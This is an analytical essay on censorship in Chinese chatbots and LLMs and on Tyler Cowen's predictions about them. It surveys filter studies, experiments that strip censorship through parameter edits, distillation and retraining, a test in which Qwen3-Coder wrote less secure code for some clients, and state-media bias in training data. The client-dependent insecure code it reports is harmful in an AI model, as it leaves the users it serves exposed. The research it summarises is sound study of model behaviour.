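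Filters that check the user's question were highly consistent. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions in all five runs, and all four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese. Filters that check the answer were much less consistent, and of the 349 cases in which one stopped an answer at least once, only 29 recurred in every run. The answers vary between runs, and a filter may react to a name that appears in only some of them. Dan1111 was right that outputs are hard to predict, and the services deal with this by deleting answers while the model is still writing them.

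Some of those deletions show that the model could answer correctly. When the researchers asked Qwen who led China, it correctly named Xi Jinping. The whole reply reached the user's computer, but the page displayed only a warning about inappropriate content. The chatbots also searched beyond the Great Firewall. Seven of the 33 websites that appeared most often in their search results, including Wikipedia and The New York Times, are blocked in mainland China.

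### Hosted and downloaded models

These filters are part of the online service, so they don't apply when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it, but what the model learned in post-training remains. In early 2024 Yu, writing for *ChinaTalk*, compared the versions of models on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, with the versions that Chinese users got. Alibaba's and Baichuan's models gave more liberal answers on Hugging Face, especially in English, while DeepSeek's gave pro-Party answers in both places. Yu used only seven statements and a handful of open questions, and some models gave contradictory answers when she repeated a question, so her comparison is better evidence that the versions differed than of how much they differed.

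More recent tests distinguish more clearly between censorship inside the model and censorship outside it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, compared how often they complied with requests on harmless political subjects and with requests critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the requests on harmless subjects and 18% of the critical ones, the largest drop among 19 models. Compliance by Moonshot's Kimi K3 dropped by 64 points, partly because Moonshot's servers, rather than the model, rejected 55 of the 200 critical requests with an error message. For ten of the 19 models, the drop was less than ten points.

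In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that researchers had found Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. People have downloaded Qwen more than three billion times, and American companies such as Airbnb and Uber use it.

Two companies published their own measurements of Qwen later that month, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) covers both. One, Interpretic AI, used Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. According to the article's Chinese edition, *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B censored 98 of the 113 sensitive questions, or 87%. After Interpretic altered some of the model's parameters, the number fell to four.

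If a small edit is enough to make the model answer, the model probably already contained much of the suppressed knowledge, meaning Alibaba had not removed it from the training text. But Interpretic did not describe its method in detail or name the model that judged the answers, and it cautioned that substantial answers are not always correct. It also distributes the edited model, so it had an interest in a dramatic result. Nobody appeared to have replicated the result by November 1.

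Refusals are the easiest form of censorship to count, but counting them misses answers that steer the reader. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) described how researchers at the China Media Project got Qwen3 to list guidelines for answering a question about China's international reputation. One guideline was that the answer should be positive. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence because the model may make them up, but researchers can still check the answers against the facts.

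Distillation is another way to test how deep the censorship goes. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model answered that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities."

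CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. It found that the distilled model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. Staunstrup, describing the same work, emphasizes the danger that models will inherit censorship but concedes that it did not always carry over fully. The experiment involved only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT had built the distilled model for financial reasoning, and training material on that subject contains little that would teach a model DeepSeek's line on Xinjiang.

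### The cost to general ability

Censorship makes Chinese models worse sources on Chinese politics, and it sometimes worsens their answers on related subjects. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Yu found a trade-off between political control and competence on questions close to politics. Alibaba's model gave a sensible answer on Hugging Face when asked whether China has the rule of law. The version on Alibaba's own platform followed the official line, but its answer included nonsense about "the rule of Frosty" and the Chinese words for "tomato trade." Yet all four Chinese models wrote good critiques of China's semiconductor policy, and Yu judged the best of them to be close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship.

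Safety training lowered R1's score on a test of general knowledge, according to DeepSeek's R1 paper. R1 answered 63.7% of short factual questions in Chinese correctly, slightly below the older V3, because it refused some of them. DeepSeek said it could have scored above 70% without the training. The loss of more than six points is substantial, but it came from refusals, so it does not show that R1 knew less or reasoned worse. Safety training also covers subjects besides politics, such as crime and self-harm, and the overall score does not show how much of the loss was due to political caution.

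Programming is a better place to look for the damage Cowen feared, because a censor has no reason to interfere with it. Hirundo, the other company that tested Qwen in October 2026, repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder to write a web service that let users register, log in and store private text, changing only the sentence that named the client. It then attacked the finished programs. Attacks succeeded against 70% of those written for an American defense contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private text, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client.

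If these differences are real, politics can affect a model's work on a task with no political content. But Hirundo designed the test to find such differences. It deliberately chose extreme clients and picked the task with the clearest differences from a set of 11, so some of the effect may be luck. It could not tell whether anyone had added the bias deliberately, and the bias could have come from associations in the training text, with no censor involved. Cowen's argument also implies that a model would write worse code for everybody, which is a different problem from writing worse code for some clients.

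Hirundo then came closer to testing that argument by giving the model extra training to remove the censorship. The share of censored, slanted or propagandistic answers on the company's own 500-question test fell from 46.6% to 4.0%, and the differences between clients that Hirundo had highlighted were no longer statistically significant. On the other ten programming tasks, the altered model produced working programs and vulnerable ones at about the same rates as the original. This suggests that the censorship taught in post-training had not been holding back the model's programming.

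That comparison cannot detect a loss from pretraining, because extra training of this kind does not supply the books and articles a developer left out years earlier. Comparing Chinese models with American ones does not isolate the loss either, since their developers also differ in chips, money and much else. To measure it, a developer would have to pretrain two models in the same way, one on a full collection of text and the other on a censored version, and compare them on mathematics, programming and reasoning. The censored version would need other text to replace what was removed, or the second model might do worse simply because it was trained on less text. None of the studies described here ran this experiment. Small models would be a start, and would cost far less to train than V3 did.

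## What Cowen said later, and whether it holds

### DeepSeek and Manus

Cowen praised DeepSeek before most Americans had heard of it, in a Bloomberg column published on January 10, 2025, *China’s DeepSeek Shows Why Trump’s Trade War Will Be Hard to Win*. After using V3 for several days, he wrote that it was one of the best of the dozens of LLMs he had tried. He rated it "in the top tier," though not as good as the best American models on difficult questions.

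Cowen treated DeepSeek's success as a lesson about chips. He argued that American export controls had hampered China's use of high-quality chips but had also sped up the development of systems that do not need them. In the passage he reprinted later that month in Marginal Revolution's *What should AI policy learn from DeepSeek?* (2025), he warned that cheap training could bring comparable systems within reach of Russia, Iran and Pakistan. He does not mention censorship in that passage.

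Cowen returned to the subject in March 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *The political economy of Manus AI*. Manus, made by the Chinese company Butterfly Effect, is an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Cowen wrote that early reports put it ahead of its American counterparts. He said it was still glitchy, but he found it easy to imagine China having good agents first.

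He thought this might weaken the Communist Party. He expected officials to come to rely on AI systems for information and advice, and he doubted that those systems weighed information the way the Party does. He argued that they looked loyal because they had "some crude, ex post censorship and loyalty training." If they really shared the Party's selective view of the world, he reasoned, "probably they would not be the leading product."

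That last remark revises Cowen's 2023 argument about training text. He had reasoned that a state wanting safe answers would have to review the text its models learned from. Now he assumed that China had let its models learn from unreviewed text and censored them afterwards, and he took their quality as a sign of this. He was also more cautious about the Great Firewall, whose collapse he had forecast two years earlier. He wrote that many Chinese people used VPNs to reach OpenAI's products, and that China could shut the VPNs down but would hurt itself badly by doing so.

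### "Think like Westerners"

Cowen set out his new position in an April 2025 column for the Free Press, an American online publication, and posted long excerpts on Marginal Revolution. He began by claiming that the leading models learn mainly from Western writing, on the web and in books, and that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area then shape them according to American corporate practice. As a result, in his view, the models share Western ideas of rationality and objectivity, including what counts as winning an argument.

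He argued that Chinese models are no exception. He thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and believed that most of its data came from Western sources. By most accounts, Manus was built on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. He concluded that Chinese models would "think like Westerners" except on questions framed against the Party, such as those about Taiwan, and that censoring a few such subjects would not change how the models thought about the rest.

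Finally, Cowen expected the thinking of Chinese service companies, the government and the Party itself to drift in a Western and American direction as they came to depend on AI. He called this one of the biggest victories in history for soft power, meaning influence through attraction instead of force.

According to the summary in TBPN's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), Cowen said in an April 14 interview that China could censor its models' answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen, but that removing the Western reasoning underneath would make the models substantially dumber. He compared the result to Francis Fukuyama's thesis that countries converge on liberalism, except that AI rather than politics would cause the convergence.

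### Revision or continuity

No retraction of the 2023 posts has turned up in Cowen's columns or on his blog. He may have addressed the subject on podcasts or video, where he has discussed Chinese AI at length. In The Free Press' *Can America Win the AI War with China?*, for example, he spent an hour with Geoffrey Cain, who writes about Chinese surveillance.

The main reason to call the April column a revision is Cowen's higher opinion of Chinese models. In 2023 he asked whether they would be much worse, and in early 2025 he put one in the top tier and thought another might be ahead. He also changed his account of how Western ideas reach China. He had expected Chinese users to get around the Firewall to use American models. In the 2025 version, Chinese models spread the ideas themselves, so the influence gets through even if the Firewall stays up.

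Yet much of the column was already in his February 2023 post, where he suspected that Baidu would need Western text to be competitive and expected Western habits of thought to spread to Chinese users. A defender could say that he had described two possible outcomes and that China chose the second. He also kept his conditional claim that a model confined to the Party's view of the world would be worse, and relied on it in both the Manus post and the April interview.

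The two readings are compatible because they concern different claims. Cowen kept the view that heavy censorship of training text would ruin a model, but dropped, without saying so, the suggestion that Chinese models would therefore be inferior. The view he kept is much easier to defend, because China's leading developers have not tried to build a model on the Party's own selection of text, so their success cannot refute it. But a reader who believed the 2023 headlines would have been badly wrong about DeepSeek, and would not have learned this from the April column.

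Cowen later criticized China's approach to technology for a reason other than censorship. In Conversations with Tyler's *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other* (2025), recorded that October, he told Wang that the United States was "way ahead" in building data centers and that China made the wrong picks because it did not involve the private sector enough. Wang agreed about the data centers but pointed to electricity, since China was adding about 300 gigawatts of solar power that year and the United States about 30. Cowen's explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek well, because a hedge fund owns it, as he had noted himself in January. But he was talking about investment in technology generally, so the remark is weak evidence that he had a new theory of why Chinese models lag.

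### How Western is the text?

Cowen's description of the training data as "largely" Western is doubtful for DeepSeek, and he gave too little support for it. A commenter in The Motte's *Culture War Roundup for the week of April 14, 2025* (2025), a forum thread, answered him by quoting the paper on V2, the predecessor of V3. DeepSeek had trained V2 on 8.1 trillion tokens, with about 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones. The commenter guessed that V3 had a similar mix. Language is only a rough guide to outlook, however, since Chinese text includes translations of Western books and English text includes the output of Chinese state newspapers.

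Cowen's statement that "the Chinese did not build their own model from scratch" is wrong if he meant it literally, because DeepSeek pretrained V3 itself. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3 may have been trained on some of OpenAI's answers found on web pages. The commenter on The Motte also doubted that distillation had helped R1 much. R1's main advance was its long reasoning before answering, and OpenAI did not show users the equivalent reasoning from its own model, so there was little to copy.

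Another commenter objected that Westerners have no monopoly on rationality and that Cowen had not explained what a Chinese "soul" would look like in a model. The objection is serious because Cowen counted even a model's willingness to adopt a Buddhist persona on request as Western, on the grounds that it treats religion as one option among many. By that standard, a model that argued like a Confucian scholar on request would also be Western. To make the claim testable, Cowen would have to name an answer that a Western model would not give.

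### What the models' answers show

A narrower claim, that Chinese and American models lean the same way politically, has some support. *The Political Preferences of DeepSeek AI Models*, a very brief January 2025 post carried by the aggregator Bored Reading, reported that DeepSeek's models have political preferences similar to those of American models. Cowen would expect this result. But similar answers about taxes or abortion don't show that two models judge arguments by the same standards, and the similarity may not hold in every language.

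The commenter who had quoted the V2 paper asked V3 in four languages who owns Crimea, using a Chinese hosting company to run the model. In English, V3 called the question complex and contested. In Russian, it answered that Crimea was an integral part of Russia and defended the 2014 referendum. In Ukrainian, it answered that Crimea belonged to Ukraine and ended with a patriotic slogan and a flag. In Chinese, it also assigned Crimea to Ukraine, then continued in the style of a Chinese foreign ministry statement. He concluded that a person who talks to a model in one language learns mostly about the training text in that language, and that Cowen had seen only how DeepSeek responds in English. One question is a small sample, but the four answers are hard to reconcile with a single underlying Western outlook.

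Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence on language in *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* paper that reports six studies. They traced text from Chinese state-coordinated media into open collections of web pages, then checked whether commercial models had memorized it and whether it affected their answers. In two of the studies, they put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, and the models described China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese. To see whether this was peculiar to China, they ran an audit covering 37 countries and found that models favored the government in languages spoken only where the press is less free.

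These results support the mechanism behind Cowen's argument, since they show that the text a model learns from affects the views it expresses. But they also show influence running in the opposite direction from the one he described, from the Chinese state into American models. Ethan Zuckerman, an American media scholar, made this point in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, published in Prospect magazine in September 2026. He recounts that the researchers found that documents from Chinese state media were more than ten times as common in training collections as those from Chinese Wikipedia or Baidu's encyclopedia. The bias also spread to Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and to some extent to English.

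State media thus fill the gap that censors' deletions have left in the Chinese web. The effect on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models requires no order from Beijing, which is why Zuckerman found it more insidious than the censorship of DeepSeek.

Cowen could partly answer this by pointing out that the two-language comparison concerned China's institutions and leaders, and that he had set Chinese politics aside when he claimed that the models think like Westerners. A model could praise the National People's Congress in Chinese and still reason about contracts or medicine exactly as it does in English. But he made that exception for Chinese models and blamed censorship for it. The *Nature* paper found the same bias in Western models that no Chinese regulator supervises, so the exception should cover them too. To test his claim properly, researchers could ask Chinese and American models about family,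 religion, duty and authority in both languages, and check whether the answers depend more on the model's country of origin or on the language.

### Does reasoning carry values with it?

Cameron Berg, who runs a nonprofit that studies AI cognition, made a bolder version of Cowen's argument in the Wall Street Journal in 2026. According to the copy in Rational Political Positions' *Communism can't win against AI* (2026), he argued that a model has to learn what coherent thinking looks like to predict the philosophy, history and science in its training text, and so absorbs free inquiry and respect for evidence as a by-product. He also argued that the Great Firewall worked by controlling channels such as websites and search results, whereas a conversation with an LLM is private and goes wherever the user's questions lead.

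Berg's best evidence is an experiment in which European scientists compressed DeepSeek's R1 and removed its censorship. The modified model answered freely about subjects Beijing had suppressed, which fits Cowen's description of censorship added after the fact. The result shows that R1 had kept the information, but a model can contain information about what happened in 1989 without its answers favoring free inquiry.

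Berg also revived the 2023 claim about quality, writing that a system trained on lies "will never be as capable" as an honest one. He cited Pan and Xu's finding that the gap between Chinese and foreign models narrows on less sensitive questions. But that finding undercuts his claim, because it suggests the damage is mostly limited to political topics. If dishonesty about Liu Xiaobo weakened a model's reasoning in general, the gap should have persisted on the other questions too.

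Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent Taiwanese computer scientist, doubts that the problem is unique to China. He told the editor of Noema magazine that every culture will align its models with its own limits. Gardels reports in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that Lee expected China to censor criticism of the Party, the West to restrict sensitive speech about race and gender, and the Islamic world to forbid blasphemy. Cowen partly agreed, predicting in April 2025 that American models would make the rest of the world a bit more "woke."

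Lee was describing what developers permit a model to say, which they decide mostly in post-training, while Cowen was describing how it reasons, which he attributed mainly to the training text. Both could be right about the same model, but they disagree about which matters more to the user. Lee also overlooks who does the censoring. An American company can choose to relax its rules on sensitive speech, but a Chinese company would break the law by relaxing its rules on criticism of the Party.

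### Which way the influence runs

On January 30, only weeks before the Manus post, Cowen (2025) observed in *China’s Technology Is Now Cool Among American Youth* that many young Americans found DeepSeek and the Chinese internet hip, though they had no particular love for the Communist Party. He could reconcile this Chinese soft power with his April column by arguing that a product can be Chinese in style and Western in its reasoning. But then the American victory would be much less useful to the United States, since China would get the credit and the customers.

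Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was chief scientist at Baidu, worries about this. Gardels quotes him as saying that African countries use DeepSeek and other Chinese models far more than American ones, and that a question about Tiananmen will get an answer reflecting the values of the country that made the model. Ng also thinks the US government hurt itself when it temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, because other governments then saw the appeal of open-weight models, which nobody can take away. His argument about values assumes that people outside China ask about Chinese politics often enough for the answers to matter, but most business users don't ask about it that often.

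Cowen's expectation that models will nudge their users is the least tested part of his thesis. Waight and colleagues note that several studies have documented how persuasive LLMs can be, which makes the effect plausible. But persuading someone of a point is easier than changing how that person reasons, and Cowen offered no evidence that Chinese users or officials had begun to think differently. Researchers could test for this by following heavy and light users of Chinese chatbots over several years, although the heavy users might have been more Western in outlook to begin with.

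Cowen treated distillation as a channel for American ideas, but it now also runs from China to the West. According to *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, and Western labs use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic data. Sequoia gives the example of Inkling, a model that Thinking Machines pretrained independently. If a model picks up habits of thought from its teacher, as Cowen assumed of DeepSeek and OpenAI, then some American models are now picking them up from Chinese ones. How much passes from teacher to student is uncertain. Staunstrup warns that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit its silence on sensitive subjects, although CTGT reported that its own distilled model had not.
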